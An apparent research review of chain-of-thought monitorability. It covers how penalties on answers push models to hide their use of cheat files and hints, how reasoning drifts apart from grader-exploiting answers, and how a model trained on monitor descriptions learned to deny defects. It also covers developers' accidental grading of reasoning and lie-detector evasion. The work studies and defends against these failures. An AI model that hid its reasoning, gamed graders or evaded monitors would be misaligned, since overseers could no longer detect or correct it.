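Let x be the task, z the reasoning and y the answer. The policy writes z first, so the probability of the whole response is π(z|x) π(y|x,z), and its logarithm is the sum of the two logarithms. The reward is t(y) − p(y), where t is the reward for completing the task and p is the penalty for what the answer says. Both depend only on the answer. The update is then

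∇E[t − p] = E[(t − p) ∇log π(z|x)] + E[(t − p) ∇log π(y|x,z)]

The penalty multiplies both terms. In the first, it makes the reasoning before a penalised answer less probable, although no judge read that reasoning. Drori and colleagues call this conditional spillover. It happens because later tokens depend on earlier ones. A model that has just written about cheating is more likely to mention it in the answer, so candid reasoning leads to more penalties. The update is correct for the training objective, because candid reasoning does lower the expected reward.

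Suppose a model can complete a task only by opening a file that contains the answer, and the penalty for mentioning the file in the answer is 0.5. The model writes two responses, and both submit the correct answer:

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer mention the file | Yes | No |
| Task reward | 1 | 1 |
| Penalty | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total reward | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total reward minus the average | −0.25 | +0.25 |
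| Task reward minus the average | 0 | 0 |

Many algorithms subtract the average reward, as in the fifth row, and use the result to weight every token in the response. This makes Response A's candid reasoning less probable, even though it led to the correct answer just as reliably. For example, if a single number u is the log-odds that the reasoning mentions the file, u starts at 0 when the probability is 50%. One update with a step size of 1 lowers u by 0.125 and the probability to 46.9%. Further updates keep lowering the probability as long as candid reasoning leads to more penalties than reasoning that omits the file. This pressure stops if the model learns to leave the file out of its answers regardless of what its reasoning says.

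The other mechanism is parametric spillover. The second term of the update is meant to change only the answers, but it changes weights that also produce the reasoning. Weight changes that stop the answer from mentioning the file may therefore also make the reasoning less likely to mention it. Korbak and colleagues had warned that shared weights could have this effect. A commenter on an earlier note about this work, *Optimizing the Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)*, expects the effect to be weaker in models that distinguish more sharply between their reasoning and their answers.

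Each mechanism has its own remedy. Reward targeting removes the penalty from the term for the reasoning:

E[t ∇log π(z|x)] + E[(t − p) ∇log π(y|x,z)]

In the example, the reasoning in both responses now gets a weight of 0, as in the last row of the table, while the answers still get −0.25 and +0.25. To remedy parametric spillover, Daniel Kokotajlo proposed having one model (the mind) write the reasoning and another (the face) write the answer. Unlike Kim and Lee's frozen solver, the mind keeps training. Without reward targeting, the mind would still lose reward whenever its reasoning led the face to write a penalised answer, so the two remedies work best together. In the earlier note's experiments, runs with a mind and a face took 30% longer, though no one had tried to make them efficient.

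### Three tasks and a trade-off

Drori and colleagues tested both remedies on three tasks, with ten runs for each combination. They also applied the judge's check to the reasoning, but only as a measurement that did not affect the reward.

| Task | What the judge penalised in the answer | Reasoning after training with the penalty | Result with both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit a puzzle's answer through a terminal (Qwen3-8B) | Mentioning the script that checks the answer, or talking about reading its code | Mentioned reading the answer from the script less often | Spillover disappeared and the reward stayed high |
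| Factor the derivative of a polynomial (Qwen-14B) | Writing out the expanded derivative | The expanded derivative disappeared | Most of it returned, at the same reward |
| Answer a question that comes with a hint (Qwen3-4B) | Mentioning the hint | Mentioned the hint much less often | Mentions returned to about the level without a penalty, but the reward fell to nearly zero |

The first and third tasks give unusually clear evidence about what changed, because the researchers randomised the correct answers. The model couldn't reliably get them by solving the problem, so it had to take them from the script or the hint. Since it kept submitting correct answers, it must still have been using that source, and only its account of what it was doing had changed.

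The polynomial task is less clear. The researchers gave the model examples that used the product rule, which doesn't require the expanded derivative, but without training the model never used this method. When the expanded derivative disappeared from its reasoning, the model may have been expanding it internally, or it may have learned to use the product rule. Learning the product rule would change the computation itself, but a monitor that searched only for the expanded derivative couldn't distinguish the two cases.

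The abstract calls the remedies a Pareto improvement, meaning that they improve monitorability or task performance without reducing the other. That was true of the first two tasks. On the hint task, each remedy alone also preserved mentions of the hint but lowered the reward. The reward there combines correctness with the penalty, so a value near zero could come from wrong answers or from correct ones that still mention the hint. A lower reward isn't surprising, because reward targeting is designed not to train the reasoning to help the answer avoid penalties.

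In the earlier note, a Qwen3-4B model trained without a penalty succeeded on 93.8% of attempts at a similar terminal task, and one trained with a penalty from a language-model judge succeeded on 82.6%. Short training may explain part of the gap. When the researchers continued one run for 40,000 attempts instead of 10,000, its success rate reached 87%, and the score for discussion of the script in its reasoning fell to 0.05. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, pointed out in a comment on the note that this form of cheating needs little or no reasoning, and that training on a single task may produce behavior specific to that task.

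The later experiments add tasks but answer only the second objection, because in each of them the model didn't need the text that disappeared. Drori and colleagues say their results are consistent with earlier evidence that models struggle to hide reasoning they need to write down. But they didn't have to search for tasks that showed spillover. The reasoning also revealed less whenever the penalty on answers fell and the task reward rose.

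### Information about the answer and about the misconduct

Reasoning can be closely connected to the answer and still be useless to a monitor. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) explains why using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If X is the task, Z is the reasoning, and A is the property a monitor looks for, such as whether a program cheats, then I(A;Z|X) is how much the reasoning reveals about A beyond what the task already reveals.

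They compare an ideal monitor that reads the task and the reasoning with one that reads only the task. Both know exactly how the policy behaves. If δ is the difference in their accuracy, then

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(A;Z|X))

and, because A depends only on the task and the answer,

I(Y;Z|X) = I(A;Z|X) + I(Y;Z|A,X)

Neither term on the right can be negative. The reasoning can help detect cheating only if the first term is positive, which makes the total on the left positive too. But a positive total isn't enough, because all of it may come from the second term.

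Suppose a policy writes four kinds of program equally often: honest or cheating, each with or without recursion. Its reasoning always reveals whether the program will use recursion, and nothing else about it. The reasoning then carries one bit of information about the program but none about cheating, so even an ideal monitor that reads only the reasoning is right about cheating only half the time. The same could happen on a task that the model can't solve without writing its reasoning down, because the reasoning must carry information about the answer but not necessarily about the misconduct.

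The theory can also err in the opposite direction, by understating how much the written reasoning helps a monitor. If a policy always cheats and always admits it, the mutual information is zero, because an ideal monitor would expect cheating before reading the reasoning. A real monitor doesn't know the policy that well and could learn a great deal from the admission. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out this practical advantage.

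A real monitor must, in effect, predict which answer will follow from the reasoning and then judge whether that answer has the property A. Anwar and colleagues call the error in the first step the information gap and the error in the second the elicitation error. They measure each with a KL divergence, the measure of distance between probabilities also used in the KL penalty. If the two errors add up to ε, the monitor's accuracy is at most √(2ε) below the ideal.

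Reasoning in a private code widens the information gap. A false but plausible justification can increase the elicitation error, because the monitor can read the words but draws the wrong conclusion. Anwar and colleagues expect the elicitation error to matter more in current models, which are not very good at reasoning in a private code. If a model uses such a code, a copy of it makes a good monitor because it can predict the answer that follows.

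In a longer version of the paper, Anwar and colleagues apply the same argument to activations. An ideal monitor that reads the model's internal computation, L, as well as the text can gain at most √(2 I(A;L|X,Z)) in accuracy. If the activations contain 0.02 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of information) about cheating that the text doesn't, the gain is at most 20 percentage points, though a real probe may not find that information.

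### Reasoning that stays innocent while the answers cheat

The monitor can fail even when no judge penalises anything. Anwar and colleagues trained Qwen models with seven billion parameters on three tasks, each with a built-in way to cheat. On short Python problems, a program needed to pass only two visible tests. On hard mathematics problems, the grader accepted any negative number. The third task was to translate mathematical statements into the formal language Lean, and the grader checked only that the translation compiled. The monitor, a separate Qwen model, read the task and the reasoning and judged whether the trained model was cheating.

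Each cell below gives the cheating rate and then the monitor's accuracy at the end of training:

| Reward | Python | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 95.7%, 92.5% | 99.1%, 31.9% | 85.1%, 16.0% |
| Task and monitor | 72.0%, 28.5% | 96.9%, 6.4% | 98.4%, 0.8% |
| Task, monitor and mutual information | 11.9%, 88.9% | 1.3%, 94.3% | 25.7%, 51.2% |

The models trained on mathematics and Lean with only the task reward wrote what looked like genuine reasoning, often with correct intermediate steps, and then gave an answer that exploited the grader. The update formula suggests that this happens because every chain of thought earns the same reward once the model can cheat successfully after any reasoning. The reward then does nothing to keep the reasoning connected to the answer, so the model may go on writing as it did before it learned to cheat.

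If so, training has changed the behaviour but not the written trace, the reverse of what happened in the spillover experiments. A replication with Google's Gemma-4-12B fits this explanation. On the Lean task, the monitor's accuracy fell from 73.5% to 17.1% while the cheating rate rose from 5.6% to 83.2%. A monitor that labelled every attempt honest would have been 16.8% accurate by the end of training, so the fall in accuracy doesn't show that the reasoning became more deceptive. Anwar and colleagues also report a drop in mutual information in the Qwen runs, which is better evidence that the reasoning and the answers had become less closely related.

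The high accuracy on the Python task is misleading too. The monitor's instructions were to assume cheating unless the reasoning outlined a detailed general solution. The policy rarely outlined one, and its reasoning scored only 0.81 out of 4 for coverage. Because 95.7% of the programs cheated, the monitor could be right most of the time without any admission of cheating in the reasoning.

Another experiment in the longer version used no reinforcement learning. Following a method by Haskins, Chughtai and Engels, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, which acted as a customer-support agent, on documents about a fictional company that hides product defects. They then trained it on documents describing a monitor that checks the agent's reasoning for signs of concealment. None of these documents contained an example of disguised reasoning. The original model explicitly denied a known defect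 in 0.7% of its answers and the trained model in 75.7%, while the accuracy of a monitor that read the reasoning fell from 97.8% to 72.8%. A model can apparently learn what a monitor flags from documents describing it, without being penalized.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the answer

As a remedy, Anwar and colleagues reward the mutual information between the reasoning and the answer. The policy makes 16 attempts at each task, and for each attempt they compare the probability of the answer given its own reasoning with its average probability given all 16 chains of thought:

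Î = log π(y|x,z) − log[(1/16) Σₖ π(y|x,zₖ)]

If an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after each of the other 15 pieces of reasoning, the average is 0.24 and Î is about 1.2. If the answer is equally likely after all 16, Î is zero. The method needs no labels, and it gives little reward to a model that writes varied, honest-looking reasoning and then cheats in the same way every time.

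Adding this reward reduced cheating on all three tasks (last row of the table). For comparison, the researchers also rewarded reasoning that led the monitor to the correct verdict, which requires knowing whether each answer cheats. That reward gave cheating rates of 5.5%, 0.7% and 6.3%. The label-free method came close to these rates on Python and mathematics but not on Lean. The model trained with it also solved fewer mathematics problems, 19.0% against 23.6% for a model trained directly on correct answers.

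It is harder to say how much the reasoning improved. So little cheating was left that a monitor calling every attempt honest would be accurate 88.1% of the time on Python, 98.7% on mathematics and 74.3% on Lean. The actual monitor did slightly better on Python and worse on the other two. Coverage scores are more useful, and they rose from 1.67 to 2.60 on Python and from 0.97 to 2.47 on Lean compared with the runs that had only the task and monitor rewards, but barely changed on mathematics. Legibility was close to the maximum of 4 in every run, including those where the monitor missed nearly all the cheating.

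*Monitorability Is Trainable*, by Anwar and colleagues, shows that the information reward can also repair a model after the damage. The longer version of the paper repeats this with a Python model that cheated 95% of the time, while its monitor was right 7% of the time. After training with only the information reward and a small penalty for changing its answers, the model cheated about 12% of the time, and the monitor's accuracy rose to 79%. The researchers suggest that the cheating had depended on reasoning that was disconnected from the code, and that once training restored the connection, honest code often followed naturally from the reasoning. The same kind of training reduced the customer-support model's explicit denials from 75.7% to zero.

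They also used the information reward to repair a version of GPT-OSS-120B that they had trained to reason briefly. That earlier training had cut the model's median reasoning length from 886 tokens to 256 and its coverage from 0.89 to 0.74, this time on a scale from 0 to 1. With the reward, coverage recovered to 0.86 and median length rose to 598 tokens. Accuracy stayed at about 46%, so the extra text made the reasoning more complete but did not improve the answers.

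### What the reward can't distinguish

The policy supplies the probabilities in Î, so reasoning in a private code can score as well as plain English. Anwar and colleagues tested this by rewarding a three-billion-parameter model when it solved a simple equation and a monitor predicted that it would fail. Without the information reward, the model omitted steps from its reasoning, and the monitor rejected nearly all of that reasoning. The model still solved almost 60% of the equations, down from nearly 100%, so it must have been doing some of the omitted steps internally, and not always correctly. Training had therefore moved part of the computation out of the text, and the drop in accuracy is evidence of this.

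In one of five runs with the information reward, the model stopped trying to fool the monitor and solved nearly every equation in plain steps. In three others, it still fooled the monitor some of the time. In the fifth, it developed heavily encoded reasoning, which had the highest mutual information of any run but ruined the model's accuracy. For that run, the researchers had told the monitor not to reject reasoning just for being incomplete, which made omitting steps less effective. They suggest calculating the reward with another model's probabilities, since that model wouldn't be able to decode the reasoning.

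A model could also earn the reward by copying its answer into its reasoning. While training GPT-OSS-120B on science questions, Anwar and colleagues told it that the grader favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of chains of thought that stated the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1%, although another model judged only about 1% to be deliberate attempts to exploit the grader. On the Lean task, 53% of the chains of thought contained the complete final answer. Many of these answers seem to have been drafts, and deleting the copied text changed the monitor's accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

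### Looking for the computation behind the text

Altering the written reasoning to see whether the answer changes can mislead, because the model may depend on having some text there, whatever its content. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports this problem in an experiment that rewarded a model when changes to its reasoning affected its behaviour. Neither the model's faithfulness nor the quantity the reward targeted measurably improved. The reward probably responded mostly to the presence and format of the reasoning, so a proper test needs a control with meaningless filler text. Anwar and colleagues' reward avoids this particular flaw because it compares each chain of thought with others for the same task.

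A rise in monitorability also doesn't prove that a model relies more on its written reasoning. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) examines reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which sometimes makes reasoning easier to monitor without a reward for monitorability. The gains depended strongly on the training data. They coincided with more concentrated output probabilities and more attention to the prompt, rather than a stronger dependence on the reasoning.

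In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found that a linear probe could often predict from a reasoning model's activations, before the reasoning began, whether the model would call an external tool. Steering the activations along the decision's direction reversed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The reasoning often justified the new decision instead of resisting it. For decisions like these, a penalty could change the explanation a great deal without changing how the model decides.

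Researchers could apply the same method to the spillover experiments by fitting probes for the hinted answer in the hint task, before and after training with the penalty. If the probes detected the answer equally early in both models, and steering along its direction had the same effect, the penalty would probably have changed only the explanation. If the answer appeared later in the trained model, or in a different form, the computation would have changed too, even though both models still used the hint.

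Anwar and colleagues used the information reward to train Qwen3-32B on prompts that contained clues that the model was being tested. With the strongest of three penalties on changing its answers, the share of chains of thought that mentioned a test rose from 11.8% to 28.1%, but with the weakest it fell to 7.2%. Compliance with harmful requests fell from 34% to between 5% and 12% in all three versions. The model might have been recognising tests more often, or only mentioning them more often. To find out, the researchers compared linear probes on the original and trained models, but they couldn't separate a change in what the model represented from a shift in the probes' calibration.

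## When developers graded the reasoning by accident

Most experiments on evasion put strong, deliberate pressure on small models. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that they had exposed the chains of thought of much larger models to judges during reinforcement learning, despite intending not to. Most of these accidents lack a proper comparison, but they are rare evidence of how weak pressure affects the reasoning of models in actual use.

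### Anthropic's errors

In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to its assessment of Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic, 2025) to clarify that it still refrained from training on the model's chain of thought. Four months later, *Alignment Risk Update* (Anthropic, 2026) described a technical error in the training of a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. In about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes (complete attempts at a task), the code that calculated the reward could read the chain of thought, and in some cases a preference model, a kind of reward model, could read it too. The affected tasks were office work, operating a computer through a graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for which Anthropic gave no percentage.

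Redwood Research, which studies the risks of misaligned AI, describes two earlier incidents in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Judges had read Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had no clear policy on whether to avoid this. A separate error had exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of the samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training.

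Anthropic revised its figures in August. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the new estimates and describes them as lower bounds:

| Model | Episodes with exposed reasoning |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

The figure for Mythos Preview is lower than before, possibly because the new estimates count only episodes that Anthropic later trained on. But the list of affected models is longer, and Anthropic admitted that it found more such leaks after believing it had removed almost all of them.

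Showing a judge the model's reasoning doesn't necessarily put training pressure on that reasoning. If the judge gives an answer the same score whatever reasoning came before it, the effect is the same as if the judge had read only the answer. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* argued that this was the case here, because a judge of office work only has to check whether the model completed the task. Another commenter thought the judge's instructions probably included general rules of conduct, which a stated intention to misbehave would break. Even a judge of task completion might take points off for a stated plan to cheat.

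Developers can test this by replacing z with different reasoning z′, keeping the answer y the same, and measuring r(z′, y) − r(z, y). Redwood Research suggests doing this automatically on random episodes. It also thinks that someone who read 100 random inputs to the judges, knowing what to look for, would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of episodes are affected, a random sample of 100 has about a 0.02% chance (0.92¹⁰⁰) of containing none of them. The same check would have had at most a 1% chance of catching the smaller error in Opus 4.6.

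Anthropic didn't know whether the exposure had significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thought it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets. One of its tests, SHADE-Arena, gives a model an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and checks whether it can complete both without a monitor noticing. When Mythos Preview reasoned at length, it succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic believed by August that the exposure had substantially damaged the model's monitorability, though it saw no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful. The SHADE-Arena result is weak evidence of that damage, because Mythos Preview was also much more capable than earlier models. To separate the effect of the exposure from that of greater capability, Anthropic would need a version of the model trained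 without the exposure.

In another test, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. The model solved the problems just as well, so its reasoning there didn't depend on a code hidden in the wording. The test gives little evidence about what the model might have left out of its reasoning.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models write down considerably less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, but he doesn't think accidental grading is the main reason. He suspects instead that ordinary training on answers also affects the reasoning, because Anthropic's models don't distinguish sharply between the two. He also expects training against the chain of thought to affect mostly the text a model doesn't need to write, and not to make the model much better at complex reasoning without text. If he is right, this training changes what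 a model writes more than it changes the underlying computation.

### How to measure monitorability

OpenAI assessed the damage from its accidents partly with tests its researchers had developed to track monitorability. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues define this as a monitor's ability to predict a particular property of a model's behaviour, such as whether the model is cheating. The monitor is usually another language model, and it may read the chain of thought, the actions and answer, or all of these. The suite has 13 evaluations of three types, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025).

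An intervention test changes the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and checks whether the monitor can detect from the reasoning that the change influenced the answer. A process test uses a problem with only a few known solutions. In one, the model has to work out the speed of a muon (a short-lived particle) that travels 1,000 metres before it decays. Experts listed three valid solutions, which use different results from relativity, and the monitor checks for any of them in the reasoning behind a correct answer. An outcome-property test uses behaviour that researchers can establish without reading the reasoning. For example, if a model passes the tests for a programming task that is impossible to complete honestly, it must have cheated.

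The score combines the monitor's true positive rate (TPR), the share of real cases it flags, with its true negative rate (TNR), the share of other cases it correctly leaves alone:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

A monitor that catches 80% of cheating programs and clears 90% of honest ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags programs by coin toss scores 0.25. One that flags every program as cheating scores 0 no matter how many of them cheat, so the score avoids the flaw that made accuracy misleading in the experiments by Anwar and colleagues.

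Intervention tests need a correction, because a model may choose the hinted answer without being influenced by the hint. Guan and colleagues give the example of a question with four options. Without the hint, the model guesses, so it chooses the hinted option 25% of the time. With the hint, it follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so it chooses that option 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 85% of the time. Researchers see only the 25% and the 85%. They can infer that the hint caused at least 85 − 25 = 60 of every 85 hinted answers, or 70.6%, but they can't tell which ones.

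They therefore give the monitor a TPR of 1 if it flags at least 70.6% of the hinted answers. If it flags 40%, its TPR is 0.40/0.706, or 0.57. The TNR is the geometric mean of two rates, one for runs without the hint and one for runs in which the model saw the hint but chose another answer. If these are 1.00 and 0.81, the TNR is 0.90 and the final score is 0.57 × 0.90, or 0.51.

This correction can make a monitor look better than it is. In the example, the hint actually caused 80 of the 85 hinted answers, so a monitor could miss a quarter of these cases and still get a perfect TPR.

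Critics have found other problems with the tests. Researchers have to discard questions on which the hint barely changes the model's answers, and different models lose different questions, so their scores aren't strictly comparable. With three open models derived from DeepSeek-R1 and three sets of science and mathematics questions, only 3% to 24% of the questions remained on average. Process tests penalise a model for finding a valid solution that the experts missed. Some of the "impossible" programming tasks can be solved. One required a program of at most 96 characters, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a working one with 93. The test would label this honest solution as cheating and penalise a monitor that didn't flag it.

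A broader objection is that intervention and process tests mostly measure how well a model explains ordinary decisions, which may not predict how openly it reasons about misconduct. Guan and colleagues report that current models' results on these tests show some correlation with their results on the misconduct tests. They used only OpenAI's models as monitors, and acknowledge that this may favour OpenAI's models over others. The suite can still be useful for following one model through training, where the monitor and the questions can stay the same.

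They did this with early versions of two large training runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. The average score rose at first and then stayed mostly level, apart from a considerable drop midway through the GPT-5.1 Codex Max run. The score largely followed the length of the reasoning.

Guan and colleagues also damaged monitorability on purpose, in models about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. When the reward favoured reasoning that made later actions hard to predict, the average score fell sharply, mainly because the model wrote much less. When the reward penalised any mention of three specific topics, including cheating, the score fell on only one of the 13 evaluations, and only slightly. They suspect that these topics rarely came up in the training tasks. An average can also easily hide a narrow change. If one of 13 equally weighted evaluations fell from 0.8 to 0.4 and the rest stayed the same,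 the average would fall by only 0.03.

### OpenAI's evidence that little changed

In its article about Anthropic, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently keeping the chain of thought out of its rewards. OpenAI later built a system to detect automatically when judges were shown the reasoning. It ran the system on past training runs and found that judges had read the reasoning during part of the training of several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected judge scored 1.5% of the episodes. OpenAI shared a draft of its findings with Redwood, which assessed them in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

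OpenAI has two main arguments that the accident did little harm. The first is that it couldn't distinguish the effect on grades of letting a judge read the reasoning from the effect of slightly rewording the judge's instructions. A judge that could read the reasoning agreed with one that couldn't about as often as two judges without access, given slightly different instructions, agreed with each other.

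OpenAI also tracked the models' monitorability scores, which stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. It repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on the score, but didn't do so for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. The evidence rules out a large and obvious effect from giving a judge access to the reasoning, which was a reasonable fear beforehand. News of the exposure had increased concern about deploying the affected models, and Redwood estimates that the evidence removes 80% of that increase. For example, if the news had raised someone's estimate of some risk from 1% to 2%, the evidence would lower it to 1.2%.

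The strength of the evidence depends partly on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. OpenAI didn't publish the evidence for several statements in its account, although it added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publication. Redwood finds the account very reasonable if one assumes that the missing details support it, but "absolutely not convincing" if one assumes that OpenAI chose what to report in order to reassure people.

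### A rare omission

The remaining 20% comes mostly from changes too specific for either kind of evidence to detect. Redwood Research imagines that GPT-5.4 Thinking mentions a misaligned, power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the trajectories that the affected judge scores. The judge gives those trajectories a lower reward and otherwise ignores the reasoning. During training, the model learns to stop mentioning the goal, and the rest of its reasoning stays the same.

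The comparison of judges would probably miss this. Redwood considers it plausible that slightly different instructions alone make two judges disagree 3% of the time. A judge that reacted to the reasoning in 0.1% of cases would add only a thirtieth as much disagreement. The monitorability score could also stay constant, because the suite tests whether the reasoning reveals particular behaviour in particular tasks. A model may mention a goal without acting on it. Guan and colleagues tested a narrow penalty that left 12 of the 13 evaluations unaffected, which makes a constant score more plausible.

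Redwood puts the chance that the exposure suppressed such statements, or other concerning ones, at perhaps 3%. OpenAI's staff told Redwood that they considered its example unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. They may have read enough trajectories, or had models search enough of them, to know that there were no such statements to suppress. Suppression would be harder to rule out for statements on a related subject that nobody thought to search for.

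In the example, a monitor would probably still work as a safeguard. If the model planned a damaging action that required some thought, it would still have to write about the plan, and the monitor could flag it. But developers would lose an early sign that the model had the goal. They might then release a misaligned model, miss harmful actions that need no written reasoning, or use the model's outputs to train its successors.

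Whether so few penalties could teach a model anything depends on the scale of the training. In the example, the penalised trajectories are 1.5% × 0.1% of the total, or 1.5 in 100,000. Redwood's article gives this as 1.5 in 10,000, which is ten times too high. It then argues that frontier training may be so large that even this fraction of it exceeds all the reinforcement learning in almost any experiment on how quickly monitorability declines.

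OpenAI doesn't publish the scale of its training, but Redwood suggests that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens. The corrected fraction of that would be 150 million tokens, or 15,000 penalised trajectories if each averages 10,000 tokens. The printed fraction would give 150,000 trajectories. For comparison, each run by Wong and colleagues used about 102,000 attempts, only some of which received a penalty. The correction considerably weakens the argument from scale, but 15,000 penalties for one kind of statement could still be enough to suppress that kind of statement.

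Redwood also considers a judge that reacts weakly to the reasoning everywhere instead of strongly in a few cases. To estimate the effect, it assumes that pressure adds up in proportion to its strength, which is true for the simplest form of the update, where the update is proportional to the reward. If the reasoning contributes a ten-thousandth of the reward's standard deviation, then training on 100 million trajectories should change the reasoning about as much as training on 10,000 trajectories where only the reasoning affects the reward. Redwood knows of no strong evidence against this rule, but notes that frontier developers probably know much more about it. It expects weak, general pressure to show up in the monitorability score before it becomes dangerous.

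OpenAI tested the question of scale by training models with various amounts of pressure on their reasoning. The pressure didn't change the properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. All but one of the experiments affected more samples than had been affected in any of the released models. Redwood finds this compelling for the properties measured. But how quickly a model learns to sound more confident may be a poor guide to how quickly it learns to leave out a rare admission, and Redwood would like OpenAI to repeat the experiments with a property closer to the second.

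Redwood also warns against focusing only on this kind of accident. Spillover from training on answers may do more harm, and so may training new models on transcripts from older ones, which can pass on the older models' habits of leaving things out. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview learned early in its training from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A model whose own reasoning was never exposed to a judge could therefore still have learned from reasoning that a judge once shaped.

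### Hiding the reasoning on purpose

A model could also make its reasoning less revealing without any pressure in training, if it knew that someone was monitoring it and could control what it wrote. In 2026, OpenAI tested whether models have this control. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* introduces a set of more than 13,000 tasks, each of which combines an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid certain words related to the problem. A model's controllability score is the share of attempts in which its reasoning follows the instruction.

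The 13 models that OpenAI tested scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They seemed to understand the instructions, since they often wrote in their reasoning that they were failing to follow them, but kept failing. Telling them that someone was monitoring them raised their scores only slightly. OpenAI also searched automatically for prompts that would improve control, but the improvements carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction.

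Larger models had somewhat better control, while longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning reduced it. One small open model's score fell by more than a factor of ten as it was trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning. OpenAI doesn't know why control is so poor or whether this will last.

These results make it less likely that current models deliberately disguise long stretches of reasoning. But following an arbitrary style instruction is only a proxy for that ability, and leaving out one incriminating thought may be much easier than writing several pages without capital letters. A low controllability score also gives little protection against the accidents described above, because training can change a policy's reasoning even if the policy can't control it on request. OpenAI warns that direct pressure on the chain of thought could damage monitorability even if controllability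 stays low. It began publishing controllability scores with GPT-5.4 Thinking, which turned out to be one of the models whose reasoning OpenAI's judges had read.

A model with poor control over its written reasoning can still leave out things it represents. In about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing, Anthropic's interpretability tools indicated that Mythos Preview represented the possibility that it was being tested but didn't mention it in its reasoning, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. Nobody has linked this omission to the accidental grading of reasoning, and a model may leave out such a thought simply because it doesn't need the text to form it.

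The evidence about the exposure itself is grades, written reasoning and monitors' verdicts, none of which directly measures representations. If the model in Redwood's example stopped mentioning its goal, its monitorability score would be the same whether or not it still had the goal. The repeated training of GPT-5.4 Instant could help distinguish these two cases if the repeat left out the exposure. OpenAI would then have two versions of a large model that differ mainly in whether a judge read their reasoning, and could compare their activations on the same transcripts.

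## Training with a lie detector in the labelling

The judges in those accidents scored text. A detector that reads activations can also influence training without scoring the policy. Developers can use it earlier, to flag possible lies while they collect the preferences used to train a reward model. Cundy and Gleave of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested this method in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) and call it Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD).

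SOLiD is meant to reduce the cost of reliable labelling. Labellers with little time or knowledge may prefer a confident lie to an honest answer, but experts who check everything are expensive. Cundy (2025), in *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, a talk about this work, says that a thorough check of one coding agent's transcript could cost thousands of dollars. Under SOLiD, experts label a small number of answers and researchers train a detector on those labels. The detector's output then determines which of the remaining answers go to an expert, and cheap labellers judge the rest. The policy may learn to tell lies that the detector misses and the cheap labellers reward.

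### The answers, the detector and the labels

Cundy and Gleave used three leading language models to write DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 conversations. In each one, an assistant has several pieces of background information, at least one of them awkward, and a user asks a question that bears on it. In one example, the assistant is part of an app that has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. Each conversation comes with two prewritten answers, one truthful and one deceptive. The facts are always in the assistant's instructions, so there is no doubt about what it has been told. However, it may still treat the conversation as role-play, one of the difficulties Smith and colleagues described.

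The detector is a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's middle-layer activations at the last token of the answer. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the conversations, using 2,925 to fit the probe and 325 to choose the score above which an answer counts as a lie. They kept another 5% for the final evaluation and used the remaining 58,500 to train the policy.

The probe's AUC was 99.3%. Depending on the threshold, its true positive rate ranged from about 35% to 99.8%, but catching more than 99% of the lies meant also flagging over 10% of the truthful answers. The paper's comparisons between accurate and inaccurate detectors are therefore mostly comparisons between thresholds on the same probe.

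No real labellers took part. A formula stood in for them, with a value R of 2 for a lie that the detector misses, 1 for the truth, and −1 for a lie that it catches. For each pair, the formula chose the preferred answer at random, with

P(lie preferred) = exp(R_lie) / (exp(R_lie) + exp(R_truth))

An undetected lie is preferred to the truth 73% of the time. A detected lie scores −1 and the truth scores 1, so the formula says the lie is preferred 1/(1 + e²), or 12%, of the time. Cundy and Gleave put this figure at about 5%, which would require a gap of three points rather than two. A later study with the same values also gives 12%.

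### When lying pays

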